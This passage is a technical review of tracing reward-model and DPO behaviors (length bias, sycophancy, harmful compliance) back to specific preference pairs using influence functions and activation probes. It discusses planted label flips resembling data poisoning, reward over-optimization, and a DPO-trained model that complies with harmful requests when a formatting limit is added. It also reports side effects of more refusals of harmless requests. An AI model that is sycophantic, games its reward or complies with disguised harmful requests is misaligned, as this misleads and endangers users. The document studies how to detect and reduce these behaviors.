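The comparison $(1,1)$ has a good label but still raises the length weight. An analyst who deleted every comparison that raises the length weight would delete it, even though it slightly helps on the concise test pair. The target matters even more for $(0,1)$, which is the only harmful comparison if the test pair is concise but the most helpful of the four if it is verbose.

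### Searching for planted labels

Min and colleagues ran this kind of search on a real reward model. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness portion of Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers. In a fifth of the data, they marked the longer response as the winner, which flipped 6.56% of all the labels. In a second experiment, they used ratings from two language models to flip 4.17% of the labels toward sycophancy (flattery, or agreement with whatever the user believes).

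They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on each dataset with low-rank adapters and ranked the comparisons by how much each one raised the loss on a validation set. The validation set for length, called Concise, contained 2,629 comparisons in which annotators had preferred the shorter response. The one for sycophancy contained 171 comparisons in which annotators had preferred the less sycophantic response.

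Min and colleagues shortened the gradients with a form of random projection that takes little compute. They shuffled each gradient's 42 million entries, multiplied each entry by a random +1 or −1, and summed the results in 65,536 bins. For 100,000 comparisons, this cuts storage from 15.6 terabytes to 24.4 gigabytes. It also makes the computation about 2.5 times faster than DataInf, which has to compute the full gradients twice because it can't store them. The compression didn't reduce accuracy in detecting the flipped length labels.

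Each method was scored by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen flipped comparison above a randomly chosen unflipped one. A random ranking would score 0.5. Influence scores reached 0.800 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy. The other methods ranked comparisons by the model's confidence in the label, its uncertainty, or the distance between the network's internal representations of training and validation examples, and none exceeded 0.62.

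An AUC of 0.8 still leaves many false alarms to check. To catch 80% of the flipped length labels, the detector also had to flag a third of the unflipped ones, which is about six false alarms for every flipped label it caught. For sycophancy, there were about fifteen false alarms for every flipped label caught.

Min and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro which response in each pair was more helpful. At the same false-alarm rate, influence scores detected 5.3% more of the flipped length labels than GPT-4o and 25.6% more than Gemini. For flipped sycophancy labels, they detected 14.8% more than GPT-4o and 11.9% more than Gemini. Both models are from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well current ones would do.

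### Bias or just length?

In every pair with a planted length label, the chosen response is the longer one. Min and colleagues did not test a detector that uses only this feature. Judging by the proportions they report, flagging every pair with a longer chosen response would give an AUC of roughly 0.64 to 0.70, which is worse than influence scores but better than all the other ranking methods.

Another experiment suggests that the influence scores also rely heavily on length. When they replaced the Concise set with a Verbose set, in which annotators had preferred the longer response, the AUC fell to 0.202. The ranking had largely reversed, just as $(0,1)$ changes from harmful to helpful in the two-weight model. Both validation sets carry ordinary human labels, so a ranking that mainly reflected the quality of the training labels should not have reversed.

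Min and colleagues then flipped the labels of the comparisons with the most harmful scores and retrained. They report accuracy on the Concise and Verbose sets separately. Combining the two gives a clearer picture:

| Training labels | Picks the longer response | Agrees with annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 42% | 49% |
| With planted length bias | 47% | 47% |
| Planted bias, then the 9.84% most harmful flipped | 37% | 49% |

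Flipping the flagged labels clearly reduced the preference for longer responses, to below that of the original model. But none of these models agrees with annotators more often than chance, which is odd after training on 15,000 comparisons. Even the model with the planted bias picks the longer response slightly less than half the time. So the scores can be used to find labels that affect length preference, but it is hard to claim that flipping them made a better reward model.

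The more convincing evidence comes from labels that nobody had tampered with. Min and colleagues ranked the original dataset against the Concise set and gave the 100 most harmful comparisons to four annotators, two of whom co-wrote the paper, shuffled to hide the original labels. The annotators judged 47 to be mislabeled, 38 correct and 15 ties, compared with only 13 mislabeled in a random 100. The contrast was smaller for sycophancy, where the figures for mislabeled comparisons were 55 and 33. In one flagged comparison, a user asks whom to call when locked out of a car. The chosen answer recommends an app for getting a jump-start, and the rejected one suggests the manufacturer's roadside assistance number.

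Correct labels, such as the 38 here, can also push the model toward length when they favor the longer answer, as $(1,1)$ does in the two-weight model. A high score is a reason to reread a comparison, but it doesn't show that the label is wrong.

The validation set also has to resemble the training data. About 50 comparisons from Anthropic-HH were enough for nearly full performance. With 145 concise comparisons from HelpSteer2, which has more varied prompts and answers from a newer model, the AUC dropped to 0.620, barely above the 0.616 obtained from the model's confidence.

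### Correcting the labeler

If the validation labels come from an expert, the same scores can show a less skilled labeler what to change. Min and colleagues simulated this with two labelers, Alice and Bob, on HelpSteer2, where people had rated each response for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each labeler prefers the response with the higher weighted sum of the four ratings, but Alice, the expert, gives verbosity a negative weight and Bob gives it a positive one. Bob's labels match Alice's 73% of the time. Alice labels 432 comparisons and Bob labels 8,218.

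The procedure trains a reward model on Bob's labels, scores each of his comparisons by how it affects the model's loss on Alice's comparisons, and splits his comparisons at the median score into helpful and harmful halves. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two halves using the four ratings, and its coefficients become Bob's new weights. Averaged over five versions of Bob, agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, though the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2%.

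This setup is favorable because Alice and Bob see identical ratings and disagree only about four weights, so a linear classifier has exactly the right form to recover the difference. Real labelers may also disagree about whether an answer is correct.

### Pruning a preference dataset

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, deleted harmful comparisons instead of flipping them, and tried to improve general accuracy instead of reducing a particular bias. They used about 8,500 comparisons between short summaries from the TL;DR dataset and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They solved for the inverse-Hessian term iteratively and averaged each comparison's influence over 100 validation pairs.

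Removing the worst 10% and retraining raised accuracy by 1.5% over training on the full dataset. That gain is about one standard error with 1,000 test pairs, and Fein and Aranguiz-Dias report that it is not statistically significant. To save computation, they also gave the reward model only the summaries, without the original posts, so it could not judge whether the summaries were accurate.

Gradient similarity, which leaves out the Hessian, was better than influence at finding helpful comparisons. Removing the 30% that it ranked most helpful cut accuracy to chance, while removing influence's top 30% cut it only to about 56%. The result for harmful comparisons is less clear. Influence was better at finding them, and gradient similarity did about as well as random deletion. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that curvature matters mainly for recognizing harmful data, but they also found that the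 two methods largely agree on which comparisons are worst. If so, deleting either method's worst comparisons should have similar effects, so some of the reported difference is probably noise.

### Length bias without bad labels

Planted flips are easy to trace because a limited set of wrong labels causes the damage. A natural preference for length may have no such set behind it. According to Moya and colleagues, it can arise because longer responses win more often, or because length correlates with quality and some of the effect of quality is attributed to length. The second can happen even when every label is correct. More data from the same source fixes neither problem.

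Singhal and colleagues tried to remove the first cause by balancing their datasets so that longer responses won no more often than shorter ones. On a dataset of web questions, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On a dialogue dataset, accuracy fell from 80% to 73.1%, while the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. The correlation may have persisted there because balancing win rates doesn't remove the second cause.

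Part of a bias may not come from the comparisons. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes an experiment with planted preferences for bold text and lists. Removing every planted pair and retraining removed only part of the formatting bias, so the rest came from ordinary comparisons or from the pretrained model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) supports the second explanation for a different kind of bias. Reward models built on Llama and on Gemma ranked one-word answers about values differently after training on the same preference data, and mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. An attribution method will still rank some comparisons as the most influential even when the bias comes from the pretrained model.

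In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), Wang, Donoway and Murfet made the most thorough attempt to trace a natural length bias. They trained Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 comparisons from Skywork, a widely used public collection. They then sampled many sets of parameters close to the trained ones and measured the covariance between each comparison's loss and the target loss, which avoids inverting a Hessian. If the loss surface is bowl-shaped, the sampled parameters spread out in proportion to the inverse Hessian, so this covariance is effectively an influence function.

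Wang and colleagues took their targets from RM-Bench, a benchmark that rewrites correct and incorrect answers in several styles, from short and plain to long and formatted. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy split, and the incorrect one does in the Hard split. The reward model scored 87.6% on Easy and 42.4% on Hard, so style often outweighed correctness. For every comparison, they computed a weight that should raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss. They then swapped the labels on the 5.3% of comparisons with negative weights. After retraining, accuracy rose to 56.6% on Hard and fell to 73.6% on Easy, while overall accuracy barely changed.

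They also reweighted the comparisons by length difference alone, a check missing from the experiments on planted labels. This overcorrected badly. Accuracy was 72.0% on Hard and 46.3% on Easy, and the score on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell by 9.4 points instead of 1.5. They did not tune the length rule and ran it only once, so a gentler version might do better. Still, the method's weights had a correlation of only −0.23 with length difference, so they depended on much more than word counts.

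The reweighting had one bad side effect, which led to the best test of the attribution. Accuracy fell by 44.1 points on Easy pairs where a harmless question sounds dangerous and the model should prefer a real answer to a refusal. Wang and colleagues looked for similar training comparisons and found 2,112 in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was more than twice as long. These comparisons had an average weight of 0.27, against 0.97 for the whole dataset. When the researchers reset these weights to 1 and retrained the model, the drop shrank to 13.3 points and the full gain on Hard remained.

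These 2,112 comparisons are mostly correct. They teach the model to answer harmless questions and, in doing so, to prefer longer answers. Deleting them to reduce length bias would also remove what they teach about answering harmless questions.

Wang and colleagues then tried a finer target, which specified the desired change separately for five types of prompt. The drop shrank to 1.7 points, the refusal comparisons no longer stood out, and the weights' correlation with length nearly vanished. But the gain on Hard was smaller, at 10.2 points, and the loss on RewardBench 2 grew to 4.3 points. The comparisons and the model were the same, so the new target alone explains why the method identified different comparisons as responsible.

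Computing the scores took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors. The weights can be reused within a model family. Those from the 9B model raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 points on Gemma 2 27B. They added only 2.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B, so the comparisons that cause length bias in one model may not be the ones that cause it in another.

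## Can a policy's behavior be traced through the reward model to the comparisons?

When a policy learns by PPO or GRPO from a reward model, a comparison affects it by changing the reward model, which then changes what the policy learns to write. The influence scores for length bias measure only the effect on the reward model, not on the policy that users talk to. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) warns that even an exactly known shift in the reward model doesn't guarantee a particular change in the final policy, which also depends on the optimizer, the KL penalty and the kind of policy.

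### The ideal case

Suppose the second step works perfectly, so training finds the best policy for its objective, reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. This is the optimum behind DPO:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Now remove one comparison and let $\delta(x,y)$ be the resulting change in the reward of response $y$. The pairwise influence formula estimates it as $-\frac1n\,\sigma(-m)\,\nabla r(x,y)^\top H^{-1}d$. The exponent changes by $\delta/\beta$, and $\log Z$ changes by the policy's average of that, so

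$$\Delta\log\pi(y\mid x)\approx\frac{\delta(x,y)-\mathbb E_\pi[\delta]}{\beta}.$$

Let $g$ be any measurable property of a response, such as its length. Multiplying by $\pi(y\mid x)\,g(x,y)$ and summing over responses gives

$$\Delta\,\mathbb E_\pi[g]\approx\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(g,\delta).$$

The analyst averages this covariance over prompts when there are many. Removing a comparison shortens the policy's responses if the removal lowers the rewards of long responses more than those of short ones. Only reward changes on responses that the policy writes matter, and a change that is equal for all of them has no effect.

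The formula also takes little compute to use and needs no gradients from the policy. The analyst samples responses from the trained policy, multiplies each one's reward gradient by its length minus the average length, and takes the mean. Dividing this mean by $\beta$ gives the target gradient for an ordinary influence calculation on the reward model. In effect, the target is the covariance between reward and length. It is the right target for explaining the policy's length, though it can't show whether the reward model is biased, since training favors long responses with high rewards whether or not those rewards are justified.

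### Three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, of 100, 200 and 300 tokens. The reference model writes them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so its average length is 150 tokens. The reward model scores the medium response 0.07 above the short one and the long response 0.18 above it. With $\beta=0.1$, these gaps multiply the odds of the medium response relative to the short one by about 2, and those of the long response by about 6. Each response ends up with a probability of about one third, and the average length rises to about 200 tokens.

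The table shows the effect of removing four different comparisons. The last column applies the formula to the reference model's responses instead of the trained policy's.

| Change in reward (short, medium, long) | Change in average length, formula | Exact | Formula with reference responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, −0.05 | −16.7 | −15.1 | −7.5 |
| 0, −0.05, 0 | 0 | 0 | −7.5 |
| −0.05, 0, 0 | +16.7 | +15.1 | +15.0 |
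| −0.05, −0.05, −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows why the choice of responses matters. The medium response is longer than the reference model's average, so penalizing it appears to shorten the output. But its length is exactly average for the trained policy, so penalizing it there doesn't change the average length. If $\beta$ were 0.05, the policy would average 256 tokens, and removing the same comparison would lengthen the average response by 9 tokens. The sign of a comparison's influence can therefore depend on $\beta$, which is set independently of the comparisons.

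### Evidence for the second step

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a related formula for the total effect of the reward. In the notation used here (their $\beta$ is the inverse of ours), training changes the average of $g$ by $\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(g,e^{r/\beta})/Z$. They tested its main prediction on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they used public reward models to score 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses had a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

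They then used best-of-$N$ sampling, which generates $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward model scored agreement higher and fell on the others. This is partly guaranteed, because best-of-$N$ selects for high reward. But they measured the reward gap on responses from a different model, so the gap at least carried over from one model's writing to another's.

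Singhal and colleagues changed the comparisons and ran PPO again. Balancing the Stack Exchange dataset by length cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.55 to −0.09. The policy's average output fell from 257 tokens to 148, below the 203 it averaged before PPO, and a simulated judge preferred the new outputs 57% of the time. On the dialogue dataset, where balancing barely reduced the correlation, outputs shrank only from 94 tokens to 82, still above the 59 before PPO. On web questions, PPO failed to optimize the balanced reward model. These experiments show how changing the data affects the policy, but they change a large part of the dataset at once, so they can't be used to rank individual comparisons.

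Length bias still reaches the policy with newer models. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained Qwen3-8B by GRPO with a Skywork reward model, and its average response on a chat benchmark grew from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. Most of the extra length was unnecessary, because when they multiplied each reward by a factor that shrinks as the response gets longer, the average stayed at 1,178 tokens and the benchmark score was slightly higher (92.8 instead of 90.6).

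### Where the ideal case fails

Real training usually stops before the optimum. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that the reward rises slowly if the initial policy's responses all get similar rewards, and that the same reward model can suit one policy and not another. A comparison can therefore affect how far training gets, which the covariance formula does not account for. The direction of the effect may depend less on reaching the optimum. *Cliff* (2026) shows that with right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO pushes toward longer responses exactly when the correct responses it samples are longer than the incorrect ones. This is the same covariance condition, but it does not require training to have finished.

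Changing the KL penalty gives a rough check on how closely real runs follow the closed form, in which a very large $\beta$ holds the policy at the reference. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty, average output fell from 230 tokens to 120 on web questions, but only from 257 to 250 on Stack Exchange, and it rose from 94 to 97 on dialogue. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) report that a stronger penalty went with a larger departure from the reference model, the opposite of what one would expect. The variance of sentiment in their summaries was 0.210 before reinforcement learning, 0.184 after training with $\beta=0.05$ and 0.073 with $\beta=0.2$. They attribute this to the KL penalty itself, but at the optimum a penalty for leaving the reference can't by itself cause the policy to leave it, so something else about the training must have contributed.

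The policy may also produce responses unlike any in the comparisons. Suppose the example has a fourth response, a 1,000-token ramble that the reference model produces once in a thousand attempts. The reward model was trained on nothing similar and scores it 1 above the short response. With $\beta=0.1$, its weight is $0.001\times e^{10}\approx22$, against 1.8 for the other three together, so the optimal policy produces it 92% of the time. If its score were 0.5 lower, that would fall to 8%. This is over-optimization, in which the exponential turns a moderate error in the reward into a large change in behavior. A first-order estimate can't reliably predict a change that large.

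It may be impossible to trace a policy's rambling response to any comparison. If the reward model scores the response highly because of a feature on which no pair of training responses differed, the behavior comes from a gap in the data, and removing any one comparison will barely change the score.

The reinforcement learning algorithm can also change response length, and that part of the change doesn't come from any comparison. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that some losses divide each response's contribution by its length. Each token then counts for more in a short response, so training reinforces correct responses and discourages incorrect ones more strongly when they are short.

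### Scoring the reward model instead of the policy

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) made an early attempt to trace a policy's behavior to preference data. They fine-tuned Llama-7B and three open Pythia models (1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters) on the chosen responses from about 100,000 Anthropic-HH comparisons, then ran PPO and DPO separately on the fine-tuned models. Averaged over models and algorithms, agreement with stereotypes rose by 150% and truthfulness fell by 25%, mostly during supervised fine-tuning, but the models got better at recognizing immoral actions.

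To find the data responsible, they applied DataInf to each training stage with that stage's loss: next-word prediction for supervised fine-tuning, the Bradley–Terry loss for the reward model and the DPO loss for DPO. For the two preference losses, they estimated how training examples influenced the loss on a pair of the model's responses to a benchmark prompt, one from before the training stage and one from after.

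For PPO, they wrote that they could not directly attribute the language model's behavior. They scored the reward model instead, reasoning that PPO's changes come from maximizing that model's reward. All four policies shared a public reward model based on GPT-J-6B and trained on the same comparisons.

This step leaves out most of the second half of the chain. It uses the policy only to generate the responses in the evaluation pairs, and the benchmark only to supply the prompts. If a policy's new response endorses a stereotype and is also longer and more polite than the old one, comparisons that reward length or politeness will score highly, even if they have nothing to do with stereotypes.

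Under weak optimization, training changes the average of any quantity by about its covariance with the reward, divided by $\beta$. For $\delta$, the effect of removing a comparison, that change is about $\mathrm{Cov}(r,\delta)/\beta$. A before-and-after score approximates this value, apart from weights that depend on each pair's margin. The expression is the covariance formula with the reward itself as the behavior, so the score ranks comparisons by their contribution to everything PPO changed on those prompts.

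There is a better pair for a yes-or-no trait that the policy shows with probability $p$. In that case,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(g,\delta)=p(1-p)\,\big(\bar\delta_{\text{with}}-\bar\delta_{\text{without}}\big),$$

where the bars are averages over the policy's responses with and without the trait. Both responses should therefore come from the trained policy, one with the trait and one without, and the target should be the margin between them.

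Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju also state that their losses are all convex, which they say makes DataInf theoretically sound. The influence formula would need losses that are convex in the parameters of a deep network, but the preference losses are convex only in the margin. Even a convex reward-model loss would not guarantee anything about PPO. DataInf also suits low-rank adapters, and they had trained all the parameters. After training, they therefore approximated each layer's weight change with a rank-4 adapter and computed gradients for that, so the scores describe adapters that no training run had used.

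Their evidence is that average scores broadly matched the benchmark changes and that comparisons they had picked as likely to be harmful mostly got the scores they expected. They did not remove the high-scoring data and retrain, and a method that only detected similar topics could pass the second check.

### Differentiating through both stages

Later work on reward models, including that of Min and colleagues, also takes the reward model's own loss as the target. The mathematics for going further is older. Chen, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Stage Influence Function*, derived influence through pretraining followed by fine-tuning. In one version, fine-tuning keeps the pretrained layers frozen and trains only new ones. A reward model plays the same role as those frozen layers, since its parameters $\theta$ stay fixed while the policy's parameters $\varphi$ change. If $\varphi$ minimizes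 a loss $J(\varphi,\theta)$, then differentiating the condition $\nabla_\varphi J=0$ gives

$$\Delta\varphi\approx-J_{\varphi\varphi}^{-1}\,J_{\varphi\theta}\,\Delta\theta.$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the comparison's influence on the reward model, $J_{\varphi\theta}$ holds the mixed second derivatives, and $J_{\varphi\varphi}$ is the policy's Hessian. If the policy is flexible enough to reach the closed-form optimum, this expression reduces to the covariance formula. Otherwise it also accounts for the policy's limits, such as parameters shared between prompts. It requires a second inverse Hessian, and the policy must still be at a minimum.

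*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made the two-stage calculation practical for language models with billions of parameters by using EK-FAC for both Hessians. Its second stage is supervised fine-tuning, as in Chen and colleagues' work. If the second stage were PPO instead, the loss would be an average over responses that the policy generates, so the analyst would have to estimate both $J_{\varphi\varphi}$ and $J_{\varphi\theta}$ from samples.

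Bilevel reinforcement learning, which adjusts a reward function based on the behavior of the policy it produces, needs the same derivative. *PARL* (2023) includes a term for how the optimal policy changes with the reward's parameters and notes that standard RLHF omits it. The usual calculation requires an inverse Hessian and a convex policy objective, according to *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity* (2024) avoids the convexity requirement by using a KL-like regularizer. With this regularizer, reward gradients on samples from the optimal policy are enough to compute the derivative of that policy's value. These methods use the derivative to improve the reward, but an analyst could use it to score comparisons.

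None of these studies ranks comparisons by their estimated effect on a policy trained with reinforcement learning, deletes the top ones, and retrains the reward model and the policy to see whether the behavior changes. A first test with best-of-$N$ sampling would take less compute, because only the reward model needs retraining. Shapira and colleagues also prove an exact covariance formula for best-of-$N$, so the test would not need any assumption about the optimizer.

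## What has attribution found in models trained with DPO?

DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, so an attribution method has only one training stage to trace. The attributions are also easier to check, because researchers can remove or relabel the pairs with the highest scores, run DPO again and measure the behavior. Several groups have done this, with very different results.

### Why middling scores beat top scores

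Zhang and colleagues used influence scores to find which preference pairs are worth training on. They took 5,000 pairs for training, 3,000 for validation and 300 for testing from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 rated the responses. They trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B. After each of five epochs of DPO, they sorted the training pairs into three equal groups by their gradient dot products with the validation set and continued training separately on each group.

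The lowest third raised the test loss and pushed the average test margin below zero, as its scores predicted. The middle third lowered the test loss steadily. The top third, which should have been the best, lowered the loss at first and then raised it, even though the average margin kept growing.

Loss and average margin can rise together when the margin grows a lot on a few pairs and falls on others. Suppose two test pairs each have a margin of 1, which gives an average loss of 0.31. If training moves the margins to 6 and −2, the average margin doubles to 2 and the average loss more than triples to 1.06.

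Zhang and colleagues argue that preference labels are subjective, that the validation gradient is therefore an imperfect measure of what people want, and that the pairs matching it most closely lead the model to overfit. They therefore propose a truncated influence function, which keeps only pairs whose scores fall between a lower and an upper percentile.

A simpler explanation for the top third's results may be that training overshot. An influence score predicts the effect of one small step, and the first steps on the top third did lower the test loss. But many further steps on pairs that push in similar directions can go too far, which a score computed at the start can't predict.

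Truncation also discards most of the information about the direction of each pair's predicted effect. Swapping every validation label would roughly reverse the ranking but leave the middle pairs in the middle, so with symmetric cutoffs the rule would keep nearly the same pairs. It removes the pairs with the best predicted effects along with the worst, and keeps those where another step would change little, including pairs the model has already learned.

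### Two cheaper stand-ins

Scoring 5,000 pairs for the one-billion-parameter Llama took about ten hours on an Nvidia H100. Zhang and colleagues replaced the exact score with two quantities that can be computed without gradients.

The first, LossDiff, requires a second copy of the model that has also trained on the validation pairs. A training pair's score is its loss under the original model minus its loss under the copy. If the copy had taken just one gradient step of size $\eta$ on the validation loss $L_{\text{val}}$, a first-order expansion would give

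$$\ell(z,\theta)-\ell(z,\theta_{\text{val}})\approx\eta\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta)\cdot\nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta),$$

which is the influence score times a constant. The real copy trains for much longer than one step, but the correlation with influence still reached 0.77 on Qwen3-0.6B.

The other stand-in is the implicit reward margin (IRM), which is the pair's DPO margin under the current model. Its correlation with influence reached 0.67 on Llama-3.2-1B but was only 0.06 after five epochs. A likely reason is that early in training, a large margin means the pair agrees with what the model is learning in general, while later it also means the pair's gradient has shrunk.

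The final method keeps pairs in the middle range of both measures. On Llama-3.2-1B it took five minutes, and after one epoch its selection overlapped with the exact one by 77%. Some of this overlap is expected by chance, because two broad middle ranges share many pairs. When IRM had almost no correlation with influence, its selection still overlapped with the exact one by 55%.

The results of training are better evidence. Zhang and colleagues ran DPO on 48,908 UltraFeedback pairs and used another 12,227 for validation. The table shows how often a judge model preferred each trained model's answers to those of the same model before DPO, on the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval. The subsets contain 64% of the pairs for the two larger models and 56% for Pythia.

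| Training pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4% | 63.9% | 73.5% |
| Random subset | 75.9% | 64.1% | 76.6% |
| Chosen by a reward model | 83.8% | 69.4% | 80.6% |
| Chosen by LossDiff and IRM | 87.1% | 71.5% | 85.2% |

On Pythia-410M, the exact truncated score reached 86.2%, so the approximations did only slightly worse. The discarded pairs were less useful, but Llama trained only on them still beat the version from before that training 61% of the time.

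Flipping up to 40% of the validation labels weakened the method, but in many cases the method still beat training on all the data. Some robustness is expected, since IRM doesn't use the validation set and the middle range depends little on the direction of the validation gradient.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the value of a pair depends on the model. This is plausible because the margin, the pair's gradient and the validation gradient in the formula all differ between models. For example, a pair whose chosen response is both better and longer could help a model that writes too little and harm one that already gives too much weight to length. Their evidence is indirect. The sets selected for different Pythia models overlap more than those selected for models from different families, and selecting pairs by GPT-4's ratings helped Llama but sometimes hurt Qwen. Training one model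 on the pairs selected for another would test the claim directly.

### Ranking pairs by their activations

A selection rule like this improves the training set as a whole, but it doesn't explain where a particular behavior came from. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri traced an unintended behavior in OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The model refused certain harmful requests before DPO. Afterward, it still refused the plain requests but often complied if the user added a formatting instruction. For example, it never complied when asked to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but it complied 95% of the time when the request included a 50-word limit.

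Goodfire's method compares activations, the internal values a network computes as it reads text. Let $a(x,y)$ be the average activation at one layer over response $y$ to prompt $x$. Goodfire collected 150 prompts on which only the DPO model complied, and only when the formatting instruction was present. The behavior vector is the average difference between the two models' responses:

$$v=\frac{1}{150}\sum_{i=1}^{150}\big[a(x_i,y_i^{\text{after}})-a(x_i,y_i^{\text{before}})\big].$$

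Each training pair has its own vector, $u=a(x,y_w)-a(x,y_l)$. The pair's score is the cosine similarity of $u$ and $v$, which is high if the chosen response differs from the rejected one in the same way that the DPO model's responses differ from the earlier model's. All activations come from the model before DPO, so both vectors measure differences in text as represented by a single network.

To check that the vector captured the behavior, Goodfire added it to the earlier model's activations. The model then complied with harmful requests much more often, but only when the formatting instruction was present. In the top-ranked training pairs, the chosen response complied with a harmful or explicit request, often one with detailed instructions about tone and format, and the rejected response refused. The lowest-ranked pairs had the opposite pattern.

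Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and repeating DPO reduced the harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead reduced harmful responses by 78% but slightly lowered mathematics scores. Both changes made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests, so part of the reduction may come from a general increase in refusals.

Goodfire takes the success of swapping as a sign that many of the pairs were mislabeled. But swapping should have a larger effect than removal even when the labels are right, since a flip changes the gradient twice as much at the start of DPO. Some of the top pairs are also debatable, such as one whose chosen response is a poem mocking a public figure's appearance.

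Goodfire compared the probe with a language-model judge and with LESS, a form of gradient tracing. The judge, GPT-5-mini, scored how much more toxic the chosen response was than the rejected one. For LESS, Goodfire trained low-rank adapters on 5% of the pairs and compared training gradients with those of 150 validation pairs built from the same prompts. When Goodfire removed 30,000 pairs, the probe reduced the behavior more than either alternative, but both alternatives did better for the smallest removal, so they may be better for finding a short list of pairs to read. Not counting the work of building the behavior vector, the probe took about 12 H100-hours and cost $30, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the judge.

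Goodfire achieved the largest reduction, 84%, by dropping every pair with a response from any of the four language models that appeared most responsible. If the twenty models that wrote the responses had contributed equally, this would remove about 37% of the dataset, compared with 8% for the top 30,000 pairs. Different ranking methods picked different sets of four models.

### When a probe approximates an influence function

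A direction in activation space that represents a behavior is often called a probe. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) shows how to derive the comparison between a probe and training data from an influence function, and which assumptions the derivation requires. Without the derivation, the comparison looks like a similarity search that doesn't estimate what training would do.

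They take as the target function the strength of the behavior's direction $v$ in the activations on a test prompt, $f=v\cdot a_{\text{test}}$. Let $J_{\text{test}}$ and $J_{\text{train}}$ contain the derivatives of the activations with respect to the model's parameters, on the test prompt and on a training example. Let $g$ be the gradient of the training example's loss with respect to its own activations. By the chain rule, the usual product of target gradient, inverse Hessian and example gradient becomes

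$$v^\top J_{\text{test}}\,H^{-1}\,J_{\text{train}}^\top\,g.$$

Replacing $H$ with the identity matrix leaves $v^\top J_{\text{test}}J_{\text{train}}^\top g$. Replacing $J_{\text{test}}J_{\text{train}}^\top$ with the identity as well leaves $v\cdot g$, which can be computed without parameter gradients. The last step replaces the direction that lowers the loss, $-g$, with a difference in activations. In supervised fine-tuning, the case Kowal and colleagues studied, this difference is the training response's activation minus the activation of the response the model would have written itself.

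In DPO, the rejected response can replace the model's own response, which gives Goodfire's pair vector. The probe leaves out the weight $\sigma(-m)$ in the DPO gradient. This has no effect at the start of DPO, when all the weights are equal, but it means that the probe describes only the beginning of training. Cosine similarity also ignores the size of the difference between the two responses.

The boldest assumption is about $J_{\text{test}}J_{\text{train}}^\top$. It means that a training step that pushes the activations in some direction on the training example pushes them equally far in the same direction on every test prompt. This is reasonable when the two texts are alike, but much less so when the training example is a math problem and the test prompt is about revenge.

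Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned language models on mixtures of good and bad examples, ranked the examples by their estimated contribution to an "evil" trait, and retrained the models without the highest-ranked ones. Probes did better than ordinary influence functions when the bad examples were harmful opinions or medical advice, which resemble the test questions. When the bad examples were errors in school mathematics, the simplest probe sometimes failed completely. The full formula, which includes gradients and the Hessian, beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets but took about 20 times as long as the simplest probe.

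Goodfire's case is favorable by this standard because the top-ranked training pairs and the test prompts both combine an objectionable request with instructions about form.

### A behavior that filtering did not remove

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tried the method on another accidental behavior, sycophancy. They asked OLMo 3 7B multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, then objected with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after it. Blank and colleagues ranked the roughly 260,000 training pairs with a behavior vector and removed up to 60,000 of them, but sycophancy did not fall.

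They conclude that the cause is spread across the dataset. About half the pairs come from one recipe, in which Qwen3-32B writes the chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B writes the rejected one. The larger model gives in to objections 13.6% of the time and the smaller one 0.6%. If the two models' writing differs slightly but consistently in ways connected with this tendency, DPO can learn it from thousands of ordinary answers, even if none of them shows a model giving in.

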